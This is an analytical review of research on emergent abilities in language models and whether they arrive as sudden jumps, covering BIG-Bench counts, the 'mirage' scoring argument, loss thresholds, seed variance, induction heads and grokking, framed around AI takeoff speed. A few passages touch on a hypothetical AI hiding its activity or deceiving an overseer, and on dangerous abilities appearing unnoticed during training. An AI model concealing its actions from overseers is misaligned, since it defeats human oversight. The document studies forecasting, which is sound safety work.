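Three further BIG-Bench tasks don't seem to show jumps caused by greater scale. Wei credits them to PaLM 8B, the smallest PaLM model, so no smaller PaLM model had failed them. They count as emergent because GPT-3 and LaMDA had scored near chance. But GPT-3 took about eight times as much compute to train as PaLM 8B, so greater scale doesn't explain why PaLM 8B could do these tasks.

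PaLM 62B raises a similar difficulty. It beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, though it used slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain this, since PaLM saw more computer code and more languages than LaMDA. They also mention that PaLM splits numbers into separate digits, which the forum commenter had expected to help with arithmetic. Performance on these 14 tasks could still have jumped with scale within the PaLM family, between PaLM 8B and PaLM 62B. But the results also show that a developer can reach a threshold by improving the training recipe.

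The tasks are also not a random sample of the things people might want a machine to do. Contributors to BIG-Bench wrote tasks for current and future models, so they had reason to make them hard, and small models are more likely to score at chance on hard tasks. Some later researchers chose tasks because performance on them had jumped. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) uses 21 BIG-Bench tasks that either show fairly flat performance at PaLM 8B and 62B and a sharp rise at 540B, or remain very hard for PaLM 540B. That is a sensible way to test a new training method, but it can't be used to estimate how common jumps are.

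One of those 21 tasks, which involves following directions, also shows that whether performance stays flat depends on more than model size. Wei and colleagues had listed it among the tasks on which no model beats chance. PaLM 540B scored 55.3% on it, and the same model scored 67.0% after a small amount of extra training with a different objective.

The choice of tasks also makes the count less relevant to Christiano's view. Two of the emergent tasks were identifying a film from a string of emoji and finding the odd metaphor in a list, and few well-funded groups are likely to compete on either. Programming attracts far more competition, but Wei and colleagues classed program synthesis and the Python programming challenge as flat because the models they studied had not yet made any progress on them.

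### The gaps between model sizes

For the BIG-Bench and MMLU entries, the table below shows the gap in scale between tested models, within which performance could have risen gradually. It compares the model that Wei credits with each group of tasks to the next smaller model in the same family, using the sizes and compute that Wei and colleagues report.

| From | To | Tasks credited to the larger model | Increase in size | Increase in training compute |
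|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 13B | 2 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| Chinchilla 1.4B | Chinchilla 7B | 7 | 5 times | 3 times |
| PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | 14 | 8 times | 8 times |
| PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | 25 | 9 times | 9 times |
| GPT-3 13B | GPT-3 175B | 15 | 13 times | 14 times |
| Chinchilla 7B | Chinchilla 70B | 44 | 10 times | 66 times |

Of the remaining 11 entries, three are for PaLM 8B, the smallest PaLM model, and eight are for LaMDA, whose model sizes roughly double at each step.

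So 98 of the 118 entries involve an increase in compute of roughly eight times or more. The gap is widest for the 44 subjects in the bottom row, because DeepMind made Chinchilla 70B larger and also trained it on much more data. That gap is about as big as the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and MMLU scores could have climbed steadily across it without this comparison showing it. If compute grows fivefold a year, the step from PaLM 62B to 540B takes about 16 months.

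Wei accepts that the curves might look smooth if researchers trained models at every size in between, but he argues that performance would still be flat below some threshold and rise above it, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. He also thinks that some behaviors are unpredictable even from a model with half the compute. This is a good answer to the claim that emergent abilities are easy to foresee. It doesn't help much with the speed of takeoff, where it matters a great deal whether the rise takes one doubling of compute or six. Only two entries in the table come from a gap as narrow as one doubling.

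Developers already save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during a long training run. These can help fill the gaps between model sizes, because a partly trained large model falls somewhere between a small model and the finished large one. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examines checkpoints of OPT, a family of models from Meta with up to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. It selects 12 tasks with linear scaling and 6 with breakthroughs. Accuracy on those 6 seemed to jump when the researchers compared only the finished models, but across the checkpoints it grew smoothly, though with a lot of fluctuation.

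Progress during training and progress across model sizes seem closely related here, though they aren't the same thing. When OPT models of different sizes reached the same perplexity on held-out text, they did about equally well on the tasks. Accuracy on the 6 breakthrough tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, but it didn't leap from one model to the next. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and one family of models, so it leaves out GPT-3's arithmetic, the case with the narrowest gap.

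Each model size also usually has only one finished model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* finds both highly linear and highly breakthrough-like curves for the same task by varying only the random seed, so a few of the jumps on the list may come from a lucky or unlucky training run.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

No comparable count has been found for the models of 2025 and 2026. Berti and colleagues reviewed research on emergent abilities and relied on the list of 137 instead of making a new one. They are more interested in whether an ability has its own mechanism inside the network, one that can be described simply and used to predict the behavior, and whether changing that mechanism changes the behavior. They note that researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 this way.

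A recount would also be harder now. Wei and colleagues relied on families of models with published sizes and similar training, but companies have not disclosed the sizes of important later models. Researchers can still compare models by date or general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a common scale, but it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a smooth S-shaped curve as ability rises. A jump would show up only as a bad fit to the curve, so the method isn't designed to count jumps.

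The strictest definition so far comes from a narrow area, conversations with people who need emotional support. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months, on such conversations. They call a change "strong emergence" only if three different statistical methods each find a break in the trend at the 1% significance level. Applying this rule to a few hundred ordinary tasks would remove much of the judgment that went into the 2022 count.

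One of the sharpest changes they describe is a drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in the score for knowing when not to give advice. It fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average over nine aspects of the conversations fell by only 0.32. When the researchers told GPT-5 to listen and not to solve the problem, its score rose by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual score. Anyone who counted jumps from default behavior alone would have recorded the loss of an ability that GPT-5 still had.

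## Whether the counted jumps come from the way performance is scored

Nearly all the BIG-Bench jumps on Wei's list come from tests that give no credit for an almost correct answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this kind of scoring can make steady progress look sudden. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites it as the reason for calling the suddenness of emergent abilities contested.

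### How steady progress can look sudden

The argument starts from loss. If a model's loss on the next correct token is L, it gives that token a probability of exp(−L). Suppose an answer is k tokens long and the model scores a point only if every token is right. Then:

chance of a fully correct answer ≈ exp(−L)ᵏ = exp(−k × L)

average number of wrong tokens ≈ k × (1 − exp(−L))

Both formulas assume that the chance of error is the same for each token, and the first also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that neither assumption is true, but they think the approximation is good enough to reproduce the published curves.

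In an example with invented numbers, the loss per token halves with each tenfold increase in training compute, and the answer is ten tokens long.

| Training compute | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |

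A developer who trained only the second and fourth models, a hundredfold increase in compute, would see accuracy rise from 1.8% to 37%, even though nothing unusual happened to the loss between them.

Small tests make the jump look sharper. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model in the table has a 97% chance of getting none right, so it seems unable to do the task at all. The test would need about 3,000 questions for the model to get one right on average.

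The illustration assumes that the loss on these answers falls quickly. A model's average loss over all text falls by only about a fifth when compute increases a hundredfold. If the loss on these answers fell at that rate, it would go from 0.4 to 0.32, and accuracy would rise from 1.8% to about 4%, which is too small a rise to call a jump. So all-or-nothing scoring turns steady progress into a large jump only if the model improves at the task much faster than at predicting text in general. The formula doesn't explain why some skills improve that fast.

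### Scoring the same answers differently

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 because anyone could query it. At the time, OpenAI offered it in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had each model multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on the longer answers jumped. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

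They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers fully right than it would have by chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula implies.

This is good evidence that small models make progress that accuracy scores don't show. It's weaker evidence that the progress is smooth, because there are only four models and the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest. The 13-billion-parameter model, where the well-known rise in three-digit arithmetic begins, wasn't among them.

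One can check that rise against the formula. Berti and colleagues quote accuracies for three-digit addition of about 1% for the model just below 13 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The formula makes −ln(accuracy) proportional to the loss per token, and −ln(accuracy) is 4.61, 2.53 and 0.22 for the three models. A power law in model size fitted to the two smaller models, taking the smaller as 6.7 billion parameters, predicts 79% for the largest. The close match is partly luck, since rounding in the 1% figure could put the prediction anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The calculation also came long after the result. Still, the most famous jump in the literature is about as big as the formula predicts from the smaller models.

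Berti and colleagues are not convinced by the arithmetic test, because a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000 (the correct answer is 9724). They also object to a graph that plots accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to almost 100% look modest. Both points are fair for judging whether the model has become useful. They matter less for forecasting, since a model that gets three digits out of four right is clearly closer to adding correctly than one that gets none.

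Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench as a whole. They reasoned that if jumps were a property of the models, they should appear under any sensible score. But of the 39 scores that BIG-Bench's contributors preferred, at most 5 showed possible jumps by the breakthroughness formula, and only 4 did in Wei's hand-made list. Two scores, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps on that list. Exact string match requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

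The 92% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because several of the 39 metrics are specialized, such as those for gender bias, and a metric that contributors use on many tasks will show more jumps than one they use on a few. Berti and colleagues also think the breakthroughness cutoff of 100 was too strict. For example, if four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, its breakthroughness is only 8.5.

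Chance may have produced some jumps too. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring metrics and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although these figures multiply to about 88,000. Either way, a few combinations would probably show an apparent jump by chance.

In the last test, the researchers produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild photographs seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments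 show that scoring alone can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* made a weaker claim in its final version than in an earlier one. The earlier version called the choice of score "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the final version has "possibly responsible for some". Both versions say that the paper does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer put it more strongly to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

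### What happens to the loss

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump, and checked whether loss on the correct answers improved while accuracy was still flat. It improved on all six, even among models trained with less than about 10²² FLOP, whose accuracy was close to chance. So the smaller models were making progress that accuracy didn't measure, as Schaeffer and colleagues later argued.

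But on the three tasks where the model has to write an answer (modified arithmetic, transcribing the phonetic alphabet and unscrambling words), the loss curve has an "elbow", where loss starts to fall faster, at about the model size where accuracy starts to rise sharply. The scoring formula alone doesn't produce this change in the underlying trend.

The other three tasks are multiple choice, where falling loss is a poor sign of progress. Wei and colleagues found that the wrong options became more probable along with the right one, because larger models give fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1. The gap between the right option's probability and those of the wrong ones widened only at a certain model size, and accuracy rose substantially at that point. One of these tasks has only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not straightforwardly use the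 loss curves to predict at what model size a jump would come.

Multiple-choice tests pose another problem for the mirage argument. The score on a single question flips from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes more probable than the others, but a test score averages many questions. If they flip at different model sizes, the average rises gradually. It jumps only if many flip at about the same size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

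### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei and colleagues also tried scores that give partial credit. On three tasks with written answers, the jump appeared under every score that BIG-Bench provided, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Berti and colleagues list French-to-English translation, also measured by BLEU, as another case.

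Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE scores can also change sharply. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four. A three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly contains no run of four, so it scores zero. In their simulations, ROUGE also dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. This weakens the evidence from BLEU and ROUGE a good deal. The reply doesn't cover BLEURT, a third partial-credit score, under which Wei and colleagues saw the same jumps.

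Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saving checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted performance on 12 sets of questions against each checkpoint's loss. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for long enough did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

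On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a collection of grade-school math problems in English and in Chinese. On these, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Another 28 training runs, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, all stayed close to guessing on these four.

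Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with the probability given to the correct option, and with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The threshold appeared with both measures. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this improvement doesn't show that the models had learned anything about the questions. On a test with four options, a model that knows nothing about the questions gets an average Brier score of 1.5 if it always puts all its confidence in option A, and a better score of 0.75 if it gives every option 25%, since lower is better.

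The same argument applies to one of the mirage paper's tests. Schaeffer and colleagues took BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, and found that the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. Du and colleagues think that only the largest LaMDA model beat the Brier score of an uninformed guess on those tasks, so the smooth improvement among the smaller models showed no skill. Their conclusion depends on a guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options.

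Du and colleagues' result is the best reason to think that some abilities have a real threshold. But the threshold marks where improvement begins, and they describe performance as climbing gradually after it. Such a threshold makes an ability hard to foresee without making it arrive fast. They also used the finer scores only on the two exams and scored the math problems by exact match, so the mirage explanation could still apply to the math problems. The figure of 2.2 holds only for their own text and tokenizer, so nobody can use it to predict when another company's model will pass the threshold.

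Some experiments with small models find abrupt changes under continuous scores too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, training runs that differ only in random seed still split into two clusters when the researchers score them by loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, though some of these, such as word length and vocabulary, describe the text a model writes rather than its skills.

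Berti and colleagues describe contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who studied two public leaderboards with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the 12 benchmarks had a sharp transition with size, even though most are usually scored by accuracy. With thousands of models, there are few gaps in size where a jump could go unnoticed. But the models come from many developers with different training data, and if each family has its threshold at a different size, pooling them would smooth out the jumps.

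### Mixed difficulty and learning from examples

A flat average can also hide two trends that cancel out. Suppose that as models grow, accuracy on the easy half of a test rises from 25% to 35%, while accuracy on the hard half falls from 25% to 15%. The overall score stays at 25%. If the hard half then starts to improve too, the overall score suddenly rises.

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that performance on easy and hard questions follows different patterns with scale in six BIG-Bench datasets. The researchers grouped questions by how well models below the scale of the jump answered them, and scored each group with a version of the Brier score. As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then better, while performance on the easiest improved, declined and then rose steadily. On this account, the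 jump in overall performance is real, but splitting the questions by difficulty might have made it possible to predict. The pattern is stronger in some of the datasets than in others.

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, conclude that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. This is a claim about how the models succeed, rather than how they are scored. They tested four model families on 22 tasks without solved examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of Hindu mythology, which depends on memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words, which Wei and colleagues had already classed as improving smoothly.

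If they are right, many entries on Wei's list reflect one ability, learning from examples in the prompt, and there are even fewer separate jumps. That one ability may still have appeared suddenly, and a model that can pick up tasks from two examples has gained something more useful than three-digit addition. The tests are also old, and Berti and colleagues doubt that the conclusion holds for later reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

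### Which score matters for takeoff

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes that the dispute is partly about how well a score reflects mastery of the task, a question mathematics can't settle. For takeoff, the relevant mastery is the kind that changes events outside the laboratory.

For some tasks, that makes all-or-nothing scoring the right choice. A proof with one false step is invalid, and an attack on a computer network that fails at the last stage doesn't reach its target. Long tasks are especially sensitive to small error rates. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. The same problem applies to Yudkowsky's AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing. The mirage argument isn't reassuring for such tasks, because it explains how smooth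 progress inside the model can lead to a sudden change in what the model can get done.

Most work allows more failure than that, because people can check results and try again. In the ten-token illustration, the model that succeeds 1.8% of the time needs about 55 attempts per success, if the attempts are independent. If a computer can easily check each answer, that model is already worth using, and the one that succeeds 13.5% of the time needs only 7 or 8 attempts. This supports Christiano's expectation that people will pay for the slow and expensive version first. The argument applies much better to programming and formal mathematics than to deceiving an overseer, where a model that fails once may not get another attempt.

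If compute grows fivefold a year, the hundredfold increase in the illustration would also take almost three years. At that rate, all-or-nothing scoring could produce a surprise within months only if loss on the task fell much faster with compute than it does in the illustration.

Partial-credit scores could give evaluators warning of a jump before accuracy rises. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend using them for forecasting, or using tests large enough to measure very low accuracies. But evaluators have to choose the finer score in advance, and it has to track the skill in question, which loss on multiple-choice answers often doesn't. The score also requires a known right answer to compare with the model's output, which exists for addition but not for a discovery that nobody has made yet. Evaluators could instead give credit for each stage of a research project that an AI completes. But if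 research ability follows the same pattern as performance on the exams that Du and colleagues tested, these partial scores would also stay flat until the threshold.

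## Experiments that train many small models

A jump on a graph with one trained model per size is hard to interpret. Each model starts from random parameters and sees its training data in random order, so the jump could be due to size, chance, or both.

Suppose a training run either acquires a skill or doesn't, and the chance that it does is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. The chance rises steadily, but someone who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean jump from failure to success. In nearly all the other cases, the skill appears at one size, disappears at a larger one, and may return at a still larger one. A second researcher who also saw a clean jump would probably find it at a different size.

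Small models are cheap enough to train hundreds of times, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must count from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds long numbers, writing the answer backwards and using hints that mark each digit's position. At each model size, they trained 250 models to count and 200 to add, changing only the random seed. They then tested the models on longer problems than any in the training data. They trained the counting models on sequences of length up to 30 and tested them at length 60, and trained the addition models on lengths up to 35 and tested them at length 40.

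At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that failed on the longer problems and those that succeeded. As size increased, the share of successful addition runs rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. A single run usually falls near the most common result, so an ordinary scaling graph, with one run per size, would show the jump and miss the gradual change. This is how the same task could produce both very sudden and very smooth curves, as measured by BIG-Bench's breakthroughness score.

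The researchers also found a real threshold. When they varied only the number of layers (successive stages of processing), highly successful addition models appeared abruptly at three layers. In counting, single-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never managed longer problems, however wide the layer was. Zhao and colleagues call the size at which a cluster of successful runs first appears the minimum capacity for the task. This can be well below the size at which most runs succeed, so the jump on a graph showing one run per size may greatly overstate how large a model has to be.

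Luck can even make larger models look worse. As the researchers widened four-layer networks, average accuracy at counting fell and then recovered. But among the runs that scored at least 50%, accuracy improved with every increase in width, so the dip came entirely from a change in how many runs succeeded.

These tests gave credit only for exactly correct answers, so the scoring effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described might have produced the clusters. To check, the researchers rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, and the clusters remained. They chose the worst token because errors are rare, and an average over the whole answer would hide them. Worst-token loss is continuous, but it is also the continuous score closest to all-or-nothing scoring, so a skeptic might want to see the same result with ordinary loss.

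### Luck in language models and grammar

The researchers ran that check on larger models. Training hundreds of language models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took two finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer to random numbers. They then trained each model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 runs per condition, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model's data mixtures.

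When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, the smaller models split into two clusters, one still near zero and one at 25% or above. When the share rose above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. The larger model already scored at that level consistently at 10%.

The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the answers. The researchers applied the dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the nearest distribution with a single peak, and got p < 0.001. Loss also showed clusters among the weakest models that were not visible in accuracy. By contrast, the distribution of loss on the training text had one smooth peak, so the models differed sharply on MMLU without differing much in general.

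A score near zero, far below the 25% that guessing gives, means a model isn't producing valid answers. The two clusters therefore mostly separate models that have learned the answer format from those that haven't. This supports the suspicion that a single change like this could have produced many of the 44 MMLU entries credited to Chinchilla 70B. The result is weaker evidence about new abilities, because the original Qwen models could already answer such questions and the damaged copies were relearning how.

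Size had a different effect in a test of English grammar. The models had to turn a statement into a question by moving a verb to the front. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does", and a cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". The training questions fit both rules. With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules. Six-layer models mostly scored 100%, but some scored zero. The larger models applied one rule more consistently, but whether they learned the correct one depended on chance.

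Many benchmark scores don't split like this. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine new copies of each of five Pythia models, an open family designed for studying training. The models had 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across the ten copies of each size, counting the existing one. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked. On four of the eight benchmarks, though, no model did better than guessing, so those scores couldn't be used to compare the models' skill.

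The copies also agreed with each other less than you would expect from their average scores. Agreement between their individual answers was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can have the same average score while getting different questions right.

### Attention and induction heads

Some of the best evidence about what changes inside a network during a jump concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads. At every token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and the ones before it, then collects information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The table of weights for a whole text is the head's attention pattern. A head can copy the right token if it puts nearly all its weight there, but if it spreads its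 weight evenly, it collects only an average over all the tokens.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a pair of attention heads that together continue repeated sequences. Suppose a story introduces Mara Quill and later mentions "Mara" again, and each name is a single token. A head in an early layer records, at each token, which token came before it, so "Quill" carries the record "Mara". At the second "Mara", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to the token whose record matches, which is "Quill", and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it works for names that never occurred in training.

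The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve, whereas learning arithmetic would barely show there.

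Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that each head could use the preceding token's identity directly, which removes the need for the first of the two heads. With this change, one-layer models made the improvement, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models made it earlier. When the researchers disabled induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all the benefit of a longer context disappeared. For large models, the evidence is only correlational and comes from as few as 15 points in training.

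Even a sudden change can be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training updates before induction heads form, where B is the number of texts per update and C is the length of each text in tokens:

updates ≈ e^13.54 × B^(−0.470) × C^(−0.589)

By this formula, doubling the number of texts per update cuts the required updates by about 28%, and doubling the length of each text cuts them by about a third. The formula explains about 97% of the variation across six settings with three seeds each. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found instead that the training time required grows with the square of the context length, but it used a simplified transformer and a minimal task. The results may differ because longer stretches of real text contain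 more repetition to learn from.

The parts of a model may also change less suddenly than the whole. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behavior, and their combined effect produced the sharp transition.

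### Grokking

Grokking involves a much longer delay. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to do division in a form of arithmetic that wraps around after 97 numbers, like the hours on a clock. They trained it on half of the possible problems and tested it on the rest. It solved the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it made very little progress on the test problems until 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to solve nearly all of them. The delay depends on scarce data, since training and test accuracy tend to rise together when the training set is larger.

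Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that such a network learns for addition on a clock with 113 hours. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, combines the angles of a and b, and gives each candidate answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113) over five values of k

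Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With only one value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high. A wrong answer that scores high for one k scores lower for others, so adding five cosines gives the correct answer a clearly higher total.

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could check how much of it was present earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on the training problems. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network relied on memorized answers and did not use these frequencies. From then until pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more but still failed on new problems. Its performance on new problems improved suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the parameters, removed the memorized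 answers.

So the general method had formed gradually, well before the jump in performance. Tracking such gradual progress could give early warning of a dangerous ability, but Nanda and colleagues found their measure by working out how a fully trained network does one simple task. They say they can't use it to predict when a jump will come.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking outside arithmetic, in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. But language models train on far more data than these models and usually repeat it much less, and Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking apply to language models.

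### When abilities appear during training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied random seeds and attention together. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds at each size. The tasks were simple: copying a string, finishing a word that had already occurred in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in a sentence about two people. They counted an ability as present once the model's most probable next token was correct.

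All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the copying task, but some of the smaller models never did. The point in training at which models learned it varied with the random seed, and was earlier on average for larger models. The probability of the correct token stayed very small, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the main rise took no more than about 0.7% of training.

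The researchers then tested whether attention explained the change. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that had the ability, recorded its attention patterns, and substituted them into selected heads of the preceding checkpoint, leaving the rest of that model unchanged. Substituting the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain. Evidently the earlier model could already turn the right information into the right answer, but its attention wasn't yet collecting that information.

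This is strong evidence about individual answers but weaker evidence about whole skills. Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads for each prompt by how much they helped on that prompt, and different prompts for one task became solvable at different points in training. For two copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, an average of 6 out of 26 important heads mattered for both. This is nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, but most of the heads still mattered for only one prompt. Accuracy averaged over many prompts would therefore rise less abruptly than the probability of a single answer.

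An artificial task suggests why attention patterns can take so long to learn. The model receives 16 random bits and must predict 16 more, each of which indicates whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of ones. Knowing two of the three bits gives no information about the answer, so a model that has found two does no better than one that has found none. During training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply as the model learned individual output bits. When the researchers biased attention toward the correct inputs, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately.

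Adding more attention heads also helped. The researchers suspect that each head searches for patterns independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the right pattern soon. This would explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier. Length made the search harder. In another artificial task, models made no progress in 10,000 steps when each state was 512 cells long, but they learned quickly once the researchers guided their attention.

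### Jumps during training and jumps across sizes

A sudden change during training need not produce a jump across model sizes. Induction heads, for example, form abruptly at about the same point in training in models of very different sizes, so a graph of them against size would show no jump among finished models with at least two layers.

Random timing can also turn sudden gains during training into a gradual change across sizes. Suppose models gain an ability suddenly, with the same chance at every moment of training until they do. Suppose also that the average wait is four times the length of training for a small model, the same as the length of training for a medium one, and a quarter of it for a large one. Then 22% of small models, 63% of medium ones and 98% of large ones would have the ability by the end of training. Anyone who trained only one model of each size might still see a jump.

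The two kinds of jump also take very different amounts of time. Developers take a year or longer to scale a model up by a factor of ten or more, but 0.7% of a 100-day training run is about 17 hours. If important abilities in large models appeared as quickly as copying does in Pythia, a model could gain one in less than a day. The public would see only the finished model, and the developer might not notice the change either unless it tested checkpoints during training.

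### The distance to the largest models

The 410-million-parameter Pythia model took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, by the rule of thumb for training compute, or roughly 1/27,000 of the estimate for GPT-4. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at that size because of the cost. They mention another group that trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, but each run used only about 1/2,300 of GPT-4's estimated compute. Nobody is likely to train 200 copies of a leading model to measure how many acquire a given ability.

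Luck may matter less as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions first became similar, then moved apart, and later slowly came together again. This last stage was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. But the study compared predictions on ordinary text, and the Qwen experiment found separate clusters on MMLU even though the distribution of training loss had only one peak. A large model could reliably learn every skill that a small one learns only by luck, and still need luck to learn the hardest skills within its reach.

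If so, a developer would learn less from testing one large model than it seems. A failed test might mean that models of that size can't acquire the ability, or only that this training run didn't produce it, and a competitor with the same resources could get a different result.

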